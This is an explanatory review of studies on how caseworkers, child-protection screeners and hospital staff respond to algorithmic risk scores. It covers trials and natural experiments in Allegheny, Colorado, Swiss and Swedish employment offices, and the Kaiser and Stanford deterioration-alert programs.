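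If the score is above 17 and any child is 16 or younger, the screener sees the words "High Risk Protocol" instead of a number. The default is then to investigate, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to do otherwise. Since late 2018, the tool has also recommended screening out some low-scoring reports about older children, but screeners can reject that advice without approval. The investigators who visit families do not see the score.

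*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines whether the tool narrowed the gap between Black and white families. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract to the county, still work with the county and have interests in a data analytics company.

The main data are 79,725 reports, mostly of neglect, from January 2010 to September 2019. Before the county adopted the tool, it investigated reports involving a Black child 10.9 percentage points more often than reports involving white children and no Black children. Afterwards the gap was 3.3 points smaller (standard error 0.7), a fall of 31 percent. Among reports with the same score and similar allegations, the gap started at 6.4 points and fell by 3.1, or 48 percent.

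The tool was used for both Black and white families, so this difference-in-differences comparison shows whether it affected them differently, but not how much it changed decisions overall. The estimate would also include the effect of any other effort to reduce racial disparities at about that time.

The gap fell most at scores of 18 to 20, where the default usually applied, which makes the tool a more likely cause. An unrelated campaign would probably not have had its largest effect there. The gap at these scores fell by 6.0 points from 9.2 because the county investigated more high-scoring reports, apparently those about white children in particular. This fall lasted, while the overall gap partly returned in later years. The default may therefore have mattered more than the score itself.

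For removals, Rittenhouse and colleagues add a third comparison. State law requires the county to investigate every report that alleges abuse as the statute defines it, so the score cannot affect that decision. If something else had narrowed the racial gap in removals, it would probably have done so for abuse reports too. A triple-difference design subtracts the change in the gap for abuse reports from the change for neglect reports:

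| Type of report | Black–white gap in removals before the tool | Change in the gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly neglect, where screeners used the score | 3.5 points | −1.8 points |
| Abuse, which the county always investigated | 2.6 points | −0.1 points |
| Difference between the changes | | −1.7 points |

The gaps are differences in the share of reports after which a court removed a child within three months. The final estimate has a standard error of 0.9 points, so it is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A simpler comparison that leaves out abuse reports gives a similar fall of 1.9 points, with a standard error of 0.3. The triple difference rules out more alternative explanations, but it is less precise because there are fewer abuse reports and the county had deleted those from before 2015.

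An earlier draft, by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), also covers case openings, which the published paper leaves out. A case opens when the county begins monitoring a family or providing services after an investigation. Among investigated families, the racial gap in case openings fell by 5 to 6 points, or about nine-tenths. Since investigators never saw the score, this must reflect a change in which families they visited. Case openings rose by 3.5 points among investigated white families and did not change significantly among investigated Black families. The gap therefore seems to have narrowed because screeners sent investigators to white families with more serious problems, not because the county intervened less in Black families.

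Some evidence suggests that decisions also became more accurate. Rittenhouse and colleagues count a case as missed if the county screened out a report and a court removed a child within the next six months. Missed cases fell from 1.5 to 1.2 percent of reports about white children and from 3.0 to 2.7 percent of reports about Black children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation also became less common in both groups. But these are before-and-after figures, and removal is an imperfect measure of harm. A court can remove a screened-out child only if the family comes to the county's attention again, which is more likely for families whom teachers and police watch closely.

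The tool alone would probably have produced a wider racial gap. A study described by the Pulitzer Center estimated that, at a comparable overall rate of investigation, the tool alone would have selected two-thirds of Black children and about half of other children. That gap is larger than the one Rittenhouse and colleagues found even before the tool was introduced, though they count reports rather than children. Such a tool can apparently still narrow the gap when workers apply it mainly to cases they used to overlook.

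### When the scores were wrong

A technical fault caused the tool used in Allegheny to show some incorrect scores. In a 2020 study, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova used the fault to examine whether screeners would follow those scores. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong.

Screeners could have done this without noticing the mistake, because they had access to the same records that the tool used, and a wrong score matches those records less well. Someone who ignored the score and read the file would also have agreed with the score less often when it was wrong. But the 2020 study found that decisions in general had moved closer to the scores after the tool was introduced, so screeners were not simply ignoring it.

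The fault affected a small fraction of reports, and the displayed score was generally close to the correct one. The episode is encouraging about small errors, but it can't show what screeners would do if the tool gave a child in serious danger a score of 2.

### A randomized trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills ran a trial in one of Colorado's largest counties, where teams of about six workers discuss each report and must decide unanimously. Vaithianathan and colleagues also developed the tool used there. It too gives a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal within two years, but it has no default.

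The score summarizes a family's history, mainly its earlier contact with child protection, and leaves out the new allegation. A child with no history could have a low score even if the caller describes sexual abuse, which the county must investigate by law. A child with a long history could have a high score even if the new report describes nothing that counts as abuse or neglect. The county trained its workers with examples like these so that they would not decide from the score alone.

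The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. Grimon and Mills randomized by household, so teams could see the scores for some families and not for others. A family stayed in the same group if someone reported it again, which matters because the average child in the trial had more than two reports. When the score was available, teams wrote it in their notes at least 73 percent of the time.

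The researchers measured harm with hospital records from the whole state. These include children whom the county never visited, so the trial avoids the selective labels problem. Children in the group without scores averaged 0.21 injury-related hospital visits. Those in the group with scores averaged 0.06 fewer (standard error 0.024), a fall of 29 percent, though the data are consistent with a fall of anywhere from about 6 to 51 percent.

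Total hospital visits did not fall significantly, and neither did visits for cancer or COVID-19, which the researchers used to check whether families were avoiding hospitals for fear of another report. Such avoidance would have made injuries look rarer than they were. Visits that doctors explicitly recorded as maltreatment were too rare to show a clear change.

Much of the evidence depends on a few children. Grimon and Mills combined five kinds of hospital visit into an index of harm. About 1.6 percent of the children without scores were in the worst-off 1 percent of both groups combined, compared with 0.5 percent of those with scores, a difference of about 20 children. The hospital analysis covers the 3,431 children reported in the first year. The researchers chose this restriction after registering their plan, but the results are similar for the full sample.

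### The same number of investigations, but different children

The county investigated about 30 percent of reports with or without the tool, and the rate did not rise even for the highest scores. The result therefore did not come from teams investigating more high-scoring families.

Showing the team the score could reduce injuries even if the investigation rate at each score stays the same. Suppose 100 children have a score of 18, ten of them are in serious danger, and the team investigates 40 of the 100. Without seeing the score, the team picks 40 children who include five of the ten. With the score, it looks more carefully at the new allegation and picks a different 40, who include eight of the ten. The investigation rate is 40 percent in both cases, but the team reaches three more children in serious danger.

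Because the two groups were assigned at random, Grimon and Mills could compare what later happened to the children whom teams did not refer for investigation. Those children came to less harm if the team had seen the score, with a difference of 0.074 standard deviations on the index (standard error 0.039). The difference is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it suggests that teams with the score were better at recognizing which children were safe. Investigators, who did not see the score, found injuries in about 11 percent of the children referred by teams with the score, compared with 6 percent of those referred by teams without it.

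Better selection would reduce injuries only if investigations protect children. The trial's figures suggest they do. With the tool, investigators saw children at greater risk, yet later harm among investigated children does not appear to have risen.

Grimon and Mills argue that the score changed what workers paid attention to. Because it summarized the family's history, teams could spend less effort piecing that history together and more on the new report. The discussion notes give this some support. When teams had the score, the share of notes that mentioned siblings or custody rose by 4.1 percentage points, and the share with words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate" rose by 4.3 points. The reduction in harm was also concentrated in reports where the notes expressed uncertainty, where a closer look should help most.

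These changes in wording are small, and the first is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The researchers also grouped the words by theory after two standard methods of text analysis found no pattern. They can't rule out that seeing any number at all would have reminded teams to consider the family's past.

The Colorado trial also found a smaller racial gap in investigations when teams had the tool. Unlike in Allegheny, the change came among Black children with low scores, whom teams without the tool investigated far more often than other low-scoring children. Seeing a low score may have made teams more confident in not investigating these families. The sample included only 170 Black children, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

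### Would the score have done better alone?

Grimon and Mills could not test the algorithm alone because of the legal rules on which reports to investigate, so they simulated a rule that investigates the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Workers had not investigated some of these children, and how much an investigation would have helped them is unknown, so the researchers tried a range of values. For children whom workers had investigated but the rule would not, the simulation assumes that going without an investigation would have done no harm, which favours the tool. Ben-Michael and colleagues handled missing outcomes in Dane County in a similar way, by considering the possible extremes.

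Even with that advantage, the algorithm alone did no better than workers who had the score, unless an investigation prevents far more harm than seems realistic. Workers did better in the estimates, but the difference is not statistically significant. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that the score improved workers' decisions, but weaker evidence that workers using the score decide better than the algorithm would alone.

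Grimon and Mills also considered a milder rule, under which the county would have to investigate every child with a score of 20. Without the tool, the children with that score whom workers did not investigate later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average. With the tool, the children they did not investigate did much better, so the rule would have added little benefit. It would also have increased the number of investigations by a fifth.

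### Northampton County and scores after screening

Other agencies use scores to decide how closely to look at a case. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) evaluated this use in a 14-month randomized trial of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors there decide which cases need closer scrutiny, and in the treated group they received a risk score along with the usual records.

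Their decisions followed the score, unlike those of the Colorado teams. Foster care placements and services increased for children at the highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

Later reports may have fallen because the extra services and placements protected children. Some of the decline could also have occurred simply because children in foster care no longer lived with the parents whom a neighbour or teacher might have reported. Hospital records, like those in the Colorado trial, would be a more independent measure of harm.

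*Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024), an earlier study, gives less reason to expect lasting benefits. It compared more than one million investigations in 121 counties before and after agencies adopted risk-scoring tools. The most common tool flags children with more than a 50 percent predicted chance of another confirmed case within a year. A flag usually leads to a deeper review of the file and a second review by a supervisor.

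After counties adopted the tools, investigators confirmed maltreatment about 1 percent less often overall. Confirmations fell among Black and Hispanic children but rose among high-risk children, much as placements and services rose for the highest-scoring children in Northampton. The tools did not reduce later confirmations of maltreatment, and their effects varied by county.

This evidence is broader than a single trial but less reliable. The 121 counties were in only eight states, and counties in the same state generally adopted a tool on the same date, so the study has far fewer than 121 independent introductions. Another change in state policy around the same time could also distort the results. The study measures later harm by the agencies' own findings, which depend on how often they investigate.

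### How decisions can change when minds seldom do

Recordings from Douglas County, Colorado, seem hard to reconcile with a large effect on injuries. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of screening meetings that the county filmed for the study soon after it introduced a similar tool. The transcripts cover 207 reports, some of which went to teams with access to the score. The researchers found only two cases in which workers changed their decision in response to a high score.

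Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. They did not object to using an algorithm, but when a score conflicted with their own view, they said the tool relied too much on the past and had no information about the current situation. This criticism has some basis for Colorado's tools, since the score in Grimon and Mills's trial leaves out the new allegation.

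A transcript can show that a team changed its conclusion after looking at the score, but not what the team would have decided without it. In Grimon and Mills's trial, someone read the allegation aloud and then looked up the score before the team discussed the report. If a high score led someone to ask who had custody of the children, the answer could settle the decision without anyone having changed their mind.

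In Allegheny, the default can also change screeners' decisions without persuading them. A screener who still thinks a report is minor may let the investigation go ahead because stopping it requires a supervisor's approval.

Even so, the trial's result is large for a tool that workers rarely seem to act on. The score kept about one child in a hundred out of the worst-off group. If teams had changed only two decisions in a hundred, more than half of those changes would have had to prevent severe harm, which is implausible. Either the score influenced many decisions in ways that a transcript would miss, or the trial overestimates the benefit by chance, which can easily happen when a result depends on about 20 children.

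A natural experiment in another large county, in the western United States, points to smaller effects. Because of a technical limitation, teams there could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares the two using difference-in-differences and about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. Vaithianathan's ties to such tools are relevant here too.

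Access to the score made teams less likely to investigate low-risk reports and more likely to assign the cases they accepted to a less intrusive assessment. Decisions about higher-risk reports did not change. The effects were modest and concentrated in the first months, as were the effects of Virginia's sentencing score. Haim and Vaithianathan measured how often teams investigated, so their results don't rule out that teams investigated the same share of high-risk reports but chose different children.

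Eiermann and colleagues report that the score also had modest effects in the larger randomized trial in Douglas County. That trial assigned the score to teams rather than to families, so one report about a family could go to a team with the score and the next to a team without it. This makes long-term effects on children harder to detect than in Grimon and Mills's trial, where each family stayed in one group.

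## Employment offices: caseworkers and predictions about jobseekers in Switzerland and Sweden

Caseworkers in public employment offices decide which jobseekers to send to training courses or other programs, and how often to meet them. Some offices give caseworkers a profiling tool, which predicts how long a person will stay unemployed without extra help. A targeting tool instead predicts how much each program would help that person. Many offices use neither. According to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026), caseworkers in Germany still assess jobseekers themselves, although several studies report that algorithms predict long-term unemployment more accurately.

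### A Swiss tool that caseworkers ignored

Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009), in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, report a randomized trial of a targeting tool that ran in 21 Swiss employment offices from mid-2005 to December 2005. They randomly gave 146 caseworkers access to the tool and withheld it from 137 others in the same offices. They randomized caseworkers instead of jobseekers so that no caseworker could apply what they learned from some clients' predictions to the rest of their clients.

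The tool used the records of about 460,000 people who registered as jobseekers between 2001 and 2003. It estimated how many of the next 12 months each client would spend in stable employment if they started each type of program, or none for now. In one example, the estimates were 6.7 months with no program, 6.1 with a computer course and 2.7 with a job-search course. The screen marked the statistically best options in green, in this case no program and the computer course. Caseworkers were free to choose something else.

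The researchers also computed predictions for the clients of caseworkers who had no access, so they could see how often decisions matched the tool by coincidence. These figures leave out two offices in Geneva, where caseworkers hardly ever opened the predictions:

| | Caseworkers with access | Caseworkers without access |
|---|---|---|
| Jobseekers | 16,566 | 14,977 |
| Decision matched the option with the highest prediction | 12% | 12% |
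| Decision matched any of the best options | 29% | 29% |

Caseworkers with access overrode the top recommendation in 88 percent of cases, and having the tool made no measurable difference to what they decided.

The computer logs make it unlikely that the equal match rates hide changes in opposite directions. Caseworkers opened the predictions for only 37 percent of the clients they could have checked, and 21 caseworkers never opened any. Even for clients whose predictions a caseworker had opened, Behncke and colleagues found almost no significant effects on the choice of program and no clear effect on employment. Since the choices stayed the same, the trial can't show whether following the predictions would have helped people find work.

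Caseworkers without access to the tool chose very differently from its recommendations, so the researchers rule out the explanation that caseworkers ignored it because they already chose the programs it favoured. The researchers suggest instead that caseworkers trusted their own experience more, or resisted a tool that might later restrict their discretion. That confidence may have been misplaced, since earlier studies of Swiss records had found that caseworkers chose programs no better than chance. Staff resistance had also helped to end a similar Canadian project, which employees saw as a threat to their jobs.

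Some caseworkers also had goals other than the outcome the tool predicted. Swiss law puts most weight on a rapid return to work, and the tool predicted employment over the next year. But in a survey, about 40 percent of Swiss caseworkers said their main goal for low-skilled jobseekers was to improve the person's situation, while 25 percent chose rapid return to work.

Behncke and colleagues recommend giving caseworkers an incentive, such as a bonus, to follow the predictions during a trial. Such a trial could test the tool's advice, but it would not show what caseworkers do when they are free to ignore it.

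### Fribourg: effort moved the wrong way

Caseworkers in the Swiss canton of Fribourg responded to a profiling tool in a way the canton had not intended. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, study 3,183 people who registered as unemployed between October 2013 and February 2014, and their 86 caseworkers.

After the first meeting, the caseworker answered questions about the jobseeker's motivation and job search, and estimated how long the person would be unemployed. The tool combined the answers with administrative records to make its own prediction. Caseworkers saw this prediction for a randomly chosen half of their clients.

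Caseworkers gave more attention to people predicted to have short unemployment, although the aim was to identify people at risk of long unemployment and help them early. When the tool predicted 90 days or less, seeing the prediction raised the chance of a second meeting within a month by about 6 percentage points. When it predicted more than 180 days, the chance hardly changed. National guidelines called for more frequent meetings with people who were harder to employ. Caseworkers did not clearly change how they used programs, sanctions or job-application requirements.

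People predicted to have short spells of unemployment also found work sooner if their caseworker had seen the prediction. The share who left unemployment for a job within three months was about 7 percentage points higher, with no sign that they earned less afterwards. By 12 months, the gain was no longer statistically significant.

The tool was too inaccurate to identify people with good prospects, though Arni and Körtner describe those who received more attention as already having them. Its predictions explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, compared with 3.3 percent for the caseworkers' own estimates. Among people whose predictions stayed hidden, those predicted to have short unemployment were no more likely than others to find work within three months. The extra meetings therefore went to people who were predicted to find work quickly but were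 not much easier to place than anyone else.

The experiment may also overstate the response. Each caseworker had clients in both groups and may have taken some of the time for extra meetings from clients without predictions.

### Predictions as a benchmark for blame

Arni and Körtner argue that caseworkers were trying to avoid blame. The Swiss system rates employment offices on an index that gives half its weight to how quickly people stop needing benefits, and supervisors often discuss the results with caseworkers. A caseworker can usually explain a long spell of unemployment by saying that the case was difficult, but that excuse is less convincing if the tool predicted 60 days and the person is still unemployed after 150. In Kentucky, by contrast, a recommendation may have protected judges from blame.

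In their model, a supervisor expects a case to end within κp days, where p is the tool's prediction and κ sets how much leeway the supervisor allows. The caseworker expects the case to last b days without extra effort. An effort of e, between 0 and 1, shortens that to b(1 − e) days. To meet the supervisor's limit, the caseworker needs:

e ≥ 1 − κp/b

Suppose κ is 1 and the caseworker expects a case to last 100 days. If the tool predicts 80 days, the caseworker must shorten the case by a fifth to avoid blame. If it predicts 120 days, the caseworker needs no extra effort. But if the caseworker expects 300 days and the tool predicts 80, avoiding blame would mean shortening the case by almost three-quarters, and the caseworker may decide that the limit is impossible to meet. A fuller version of the model adds luck, so effort only improves the odds of meeting the limit, and it matters most when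 the caseworker expects to finish close to the limit. Caseworkers should therefore respond most when both they and the tool expect a short case.

The results partly fit the model. Where the tool predicted 90 days or less and the caseworker expected the same, the estimates imply that seeing the prediction raised the chance of an early second meeting by about 13 percentage points. Where the tool predicted 90 days or less but the caseworker expected 91 to 180, there was no increase. However, the estimated increase was about 6 points where the caseworker expected more than 180 days, which is where the model predicts the weakest response. These estimates come from small groups and are imprecise.

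Arni and Körtner also consider cream-skimming, in which staff concentrate on easy cases because these produce good results. This explanation implies that caseworkers would favour people they expected to find work quickly even without seeing a prediction, but they did not.

The blame model depends on supervisors seeing the predictions, which the researchers assume but do not test. Caseworkers may instead have felt more confident that an early meeting would help when the prediction matched their own judgment. An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing predictions to all caseworkers but only to some supervisors.

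### Sweden: caseworkers compared with the tool alone

The Swiss trials compare caseworkers with and without a tool. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, compares caseworkers who have a tool against the tool alone. The data are 130,705 decisions that 892 Swedish caseworkers made in 2022.

The Swedish tool used 26 facts, including age, work history and the local unemployment rate, to score how likely a person was to find work within six months without help. It recommended independent job search if the score was above a cutoff, and a program such as coaching or training otherwise. Caseworkers saw the recommendation but not the score. They had considerable freedom to override the recommendation, but needed a committee's approval to move someone into job-search coaching against the tool's advice.

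Jobseekers booked a remote meeting without knowing which caseworker would take it, and the agency distributed the meetings among caseworkers with no regular pattern. Rambjer finds that caseworkers who often overrode and those who rarely did received very similar jobseekers.

Caseworkers overrode 13.5 percent of recommendations. Like the mid-Atlantic bail judges, they rejected one kind of advice much more often than the other, overriding 54 percent of recommendations for a program and about 9 percent of recommendations to search independently. Even so, they placed about 13 percent of jobseekers in programs, compared with the 9 percent the tool would have placed.

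The recommendation seems to have had no influence on decisions about jobseekers near the cutoff. At the cutoff, the share of people whom the tool advised to search independently jumps from zero to about 95 percent, but the share who actually did so does not jump. However, the records don't directly show the decision. Rambjer inferred it mainly from whether the person started a program within three months, so some apparent overrides may be people who found a job before their program began.

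### Overrides made assignment less targeted on need

Rambjer first tests whether caseworkers gave programs to the people least likely to find work on their own. If they did, a large share of the people they left to search on their own should have found jobs. Rambjer uses the extrapolation method from the bail study to compare this share with the share who would have found jobs if the tool had chosen the same number of people to search on their own.

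Employment within six months was 1.3 percentage points lower among the people caseworkers left to search independently than it would have been if the tool had made the decisions. Caseworkers left about 874 of every 1,000 jobseekers to search independently, so the difference amounts to about 11 fewer people in work for every 1,000 jobseekers. Only 20 percent of caseworkers did better than the tool. These caseworkers had no more experience than the others, but they overrode the tool slightly less often.

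Caseworkers did slightly better than random assignment, by 0.5 points. The paper's table of results shows this, although one sentence in the paper describes them as doing worse.

The tool was not very accurate. It classified 68 percent of outcomes correctly, compared with 57 percent for random guessing, and the agency replaced it in 2023. The agency had also made the tool's recommendations less accurate by varying the cutoff with how long a person had been unemployed. The original scores would have outperformed caseworkers by 2.2 points instead of 1.3.

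These results rely heavily on the extrapolation. When Rambjer instead assumed the best and worst possible values for the missing outcomes, the resulting range was too wide to be informative. In the bail study, a similar check left the main finding almost unchanged.

### Need is different from benefit

Even if the 1.3-point estimate is right, it does not show that the overrides were mistakes. The people most likely to stay unemployed are not always the people whom a program would help most. Suppose two people are competing for one place:

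| | Chance of a job without the program | Chance of a job with the program | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 20% | 22% | 2 points |
| Person B | 50% | 65% | 15 points |

A perfectly accurate profiling tool would recommend the program for A, who has the greater need. A caseworker who wanted as many people as possible to find work would override the tool and choose B. The override would be right for that goal, even though the tool's prediction about A was accurate.

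Someone has to decide how much need and benefit each matter. In Rambjer's framework, the value of giving a person a place is:

α × need + (1 − α) × benefit

Need is the chance of staying unemployed without the program, and α is the weight on need, from 0 to 1. A's value is 0.80α + 0.02(1 − α), and B's is 0.50α + 0.15(1 − α). B should get the place if α is below about 0.30, and A should get it if α is above that.

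Rambjer proves that ranking people by need is always best only if the benefit of a program falls steadily as a person's chance of finding work without it rises. An average tendency in that direction is not enough, because pairs like A and B can still exist. Imai and colleagues proposed a triage score for bail that relies on the same distinction between a person's risk and the effect of a decision on that risk.

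The Swedish government wants its employment service both to help people at risk of long-term unemployment and to match people with jobs. *Prediction versus discretion*, a project description by Fredriksson and Rambjer, notes that caseworkers may prioritise jobseekers by need or by how much they would benefit, while the tool is designed only to identify risk.

Benefit is harder to predict than need, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without a program. But according to *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025), research on Belgian records suggests that simple rules based on estimated benefit would have produced better results than caseworkers or random assignment. The Swiss tool of 2005 also estimated benefit, but its predictions could not help because caseworkers ignored them.

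### Did the overrides raise employment?

If Swedish caseworkers were choosing people who would benefit more, their overrides should have raised total employment. Rambjer tests this by comparing jobseekers whose caseworkers overrode often with those whose caseworkers rarely did.

The estimates imply that overriding at the average rate, rather than never, lowered the share of people who found full-time work within six months by 1.4 percentage points and earnings over that period by about 3 percent. Within 12 months, the estimated fall in employment was about 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

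People often search less for work while in a program, so placing more people in programs can temporarily reduce employment. But Rambjer finds that most of the six-month fall came from which people caseworkers chose rather than how many. Caseworkers may have tried to choose people who would benefit but misjudged who would. Some programs may also take more than a year to help participants, and the study has little reliable data beyond that point.

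The comparison would be misleading if caseworkers who overrode often were also better or worse at picking the right program for each person. Rambjer finds no clear sign of this.

Caseworkers had to give a reason when they rejected a recommendation for job-search coaching, and these reasons suggest that many overrides had little to do with predicting who would benefit. When caseworkers left someone to search independently instead, the most common reason was that the person already had some work or would start a job soon. Others were ineligible because they sat on a company's board or already had help from an organization funded by employers and unions.

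In 502 cases, the caseworker wrote that the person had a good chance of finding work. Employment in this group was 6.8 points above the estimated average for all jobseekers, so caseworkers could identify some people who did not need a program. But in the 195 cases where the jobseeker had declined the program, employment was 32 points below average. Respecting a jobseeker's wishes may be a good reason for an override, but declining a program is a poor sign that someone can manage without help.

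### Natives and immigrants

The tool recommended programs for 16.1 percent of immigrants and 6.6 percent of natives. Caseworkers narrowed this gap, placing 15.3 percent of immigrants and 12.7 percent of natives in programs.

Rambjer concludes that the tool was biased against natives, because the gap was still about 7 points after adjusting for each group's average chance of finding work. That gap alone doesn't prove that the tool underestimated immigrants' prospects. The adjustment assumes that access should vary in proportion to the average, but the tool selected only the lowest-scoring people. A modest difference between two groups' averages can produce a much larger difference in the share of each group that scores low enough to be selected.

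It is also unclear whether natives gained from the extra places. The estimates imply that overrides, at their average rate, lowered natives' employment within six months by about 1.6 percentage points. The effect on immigrants was not detectable, but that estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be the same for both groups.

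## Hospitals: alerts that a patient is getting worse

A hospital patient's condition can change within hours, faster than a jobseeker's prospects. An employment office can work from one prediction per person, but some hospitals run software that recalculates each patient's risk score as often as every 15 minutes. When the score reaches a threshold, the software alerts a nurse or doctor.

Most of these alerts, like most child protection scores, come without a recommendation, so researchers seldom have overrides to count. Staff examine the patient and choose what to do, and if nobody responds, ordinary care continues. Researchers cannot test the algorithm alone, as they can in bail studies, because a score cannot treat patients.

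Selective labels are less of a problem here than in bail decisions, because hospitals record deaths whatever the staff decided. But when a doctor acts on a correct alert and the patient recovers, the alert can look false, because the record may look the same as that of a patient who was never in danger.

### From score to treatment

An alert helps a patient only if several steps succeed in turn:

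patients helped = N × s × r × c × b

N is the number of patients who would get worse without alerts, s is the share of those patients whose score crosses the threshold in time, and r is the share of the resulting alerts that lead someone to examine the patient. Of those examinations, c is the share that change treatment, and b is the share of those changes that prevent harm.

Suppose the software flags 50 of 100 patients who would get worse. Staff examine 40 of those and change treatment for 20, and five of the 20 avoid harm as a result. A trial that measured only harm would find a small effect or none, and could not show which step was weakest.

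The score itself may be poor or late. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital encounters. The Epic Deterioration Index, which the software company Epic builds into its electronic records, did worse than the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which staff can work out without a computer. At its high-risk threshold, Epic's index gave a median warning of one hour, compared with eight hours for NEWS and 11 hours for eCART, a machine-learning score that was the best of the six.

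A better score does not help if staff ignore it. Duke University's hospital automated NEWS and sent the alerts to ward nurses, who largely disregarded them, and neither deaths nor admissions to intensive care changed. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, the system caused significant alarm fatigue, in which staff stop responding because so many alarms are false. Lowering the alert threshold catches more patients but also adds false alarms, so a loss in r can cancel the gain in s.

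Staff may also respond to an alert about a patient they already knew was getting worse. The alert then changes nothing, even though the score was right and they acted on it.

### Kaiser Permanente: nurses who screen the alerts

Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system with 21 hospitals, designed its alert program with alarm fatigue in mind. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) describes the program and its results.

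Every hour, the software used laboratory tests, vital signs, existing illnesses and other records to estimate each ward patient's risk of getting worse. Getting worse meant an unplanned move to intensive care, or death on the ward, among patients who wanted resuscitation if their heart stopped. The software sent an alert when the risk over the next 12 hours reached 8 percent. At that threshold, it produced about one new alert a day for every 35 patients and caught 49 percent of the patients who went on to get worse.

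Specially trained nurses monitored these alerts remotely, and ward staff did not see them. When a patient reached the threshold, a remote nurse reviewed the chart and contacted a rapid-response nurse at the hospital. Rapid-response nurses were on duty around the clock and had no regular patients. The rapid-response nurse assessed the patient and called the patient's doctor, who could begin a rescue protocol, arrange an urgent palliative care consultation, or both. The rescue protocol might include a move to intensive care. The remote nurse then checked that staff followed the program's standards.

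Kaiser first tried the software at two pilot hospitals, where clinicians saw the scores on a dashboard. The main analysis covers only the other 19, which started using the software on different dates between August 2016 and January 2019. The three hospitals with the most expected deaths and other outcomes went first, in random order. The other 16 followed in an order based on practical and geographic considerations.

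Escobar and colleagues calculated scores afterwards for all patients at all 19 hospitals, including hospitals where the program had not yet started. This let them compare patients who set off an alert with patients who would have set one off if the program had been running. The comparison group also includes patients from the year before the first launch. The Dane County researchers similarly computed recommendations that some judges never saw.

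Of 548,838 hospital stays, 43,949 reached the threshold, 15,487 of them at live hospitals. Within 30 days of the alert, 15.8 percent of patients at live hospitals died, compared with 20.4 percent of the comparison group. Part of that gap could reflect a general decline in deaths over time, because most of the comparison cases came earlier. The main estimates therefore adjust for time trends, for lasting differences between hospitals and for how ill each patient was. They also cover patients who never reached the threshold:

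| Risk at live hospitals relative to hospitals not yet live (95% interval) | Patients who reached the threshold | Patients who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 0.84 (0.78–0.90) | 0.97 (0.93–1.02) |
| Intensive care within 30 days | 0.91 (0.84–0.98) | 0.94 (0.89–0.99) |

Among patients who reached the threshold, the risk of death was 16 percent lower and the risk of intensive care 9 percent lower. Escobar and colleagues estimate that the program prevented three deaths per 1,000 ward patients, or 520 a year. Three deaths per 1,000 would be about 460 a year, based on the 153,000 annual hospital stays they cite.

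The second column of the table covers patients who never had an alert. Escobar and colleagues included it to see whether attention to flagged patients harmed the others, and found no increase in deaths. The column also helps separate the program's effect from general improvements in care, which should have reduced deaths in both groups. Deaths among patients without alerts barely fell, which supports the view that the alerts mattered, although a general improvement might help the sickest patients most. The result for intensive care is less convincing, because admissions fell almost as much among patients without alerts.

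Most of the evidence comes from the first six hospitals to go live, which supplied about three-quarters of the cases treated after launch. The last to go live supplied only 71.

### What the Kaiser study shows about judgment

People made decisions at three points in Kaiser's program. The remote nurse decided whether the chart supported the alert, the rapid-response nurse assessed the patient, and the doctor chose the treatment. The study compares this whole arrangement with ordinary care, so it cannot show how much any of the three contributed or whether the remote nurses filtered out the right alerts. A hospital could test the remote nurses' filtering by sending a random half of its alerts straight to the ward.

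The study also cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the staffing. Hospitals where the system was live had a dedicated nurse available day and night, training for their clinicians and a standard procedure for patients who were getting worse. Some of the benefit might have appeared if those nurses had walked the wards looking for sick patients without using the score.

It is also unclear what clinicians did differently. Escobar and colleagues could not determine when clinicians acted after an alert or what they did. They found no clinically significant differences in how often staff measured vital signs, which therapies patients received or whether patients changed their wishes about resuscitation. Patients at hospitals with live alerts were less likely to die without a referral to palliative care, but such a referral is not meant to prevent death.

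Staff may have given the same treatments a few hours sooner, which could save lives without changing how many patients received them. But Escobar and colleagues acknowledge that "broad institutional cultural change" could explain the better outcomes. The study is good evidence that fewer patients died after the hospitals adopted the program, but much weaker evidence that clinicians' responses to the scores prevented those deaths.

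### Stanford: patients on either side of a score of 65

Stanford Hospital used the Epic Deterioration Index, the score that did worse than NEWS in the 2024 comparison. The index runs from 0 to 100, and the software updates it every 15 minutes from 31 clinical measures. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) study what happened when a score of 65 began to trigger an alert on four general medical units.

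The alert went to the patient's nurse and doctor at the same time, with instructions to meet briefly, work through a checklist of possible causes, and consider preventive steps. It did not require any particular treatment. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, a protocol for the project, explains that nurses and doctors needed help communicating because nurses at the hospital spent most of the day on one unit, while doctors moved between many.

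In tests on earlier patients, about 20 percent of those the index flagged got worse within the next six to 18 hours, according to *How AI improves physician and nurse collaboration* (Armitage, 2024), an interview with the study's senior author, Ron Li. The threshold also caught only about 20 percent of the patients who got worse. Li describes the intervention as "basically a conversation that otherwise may not have happened".

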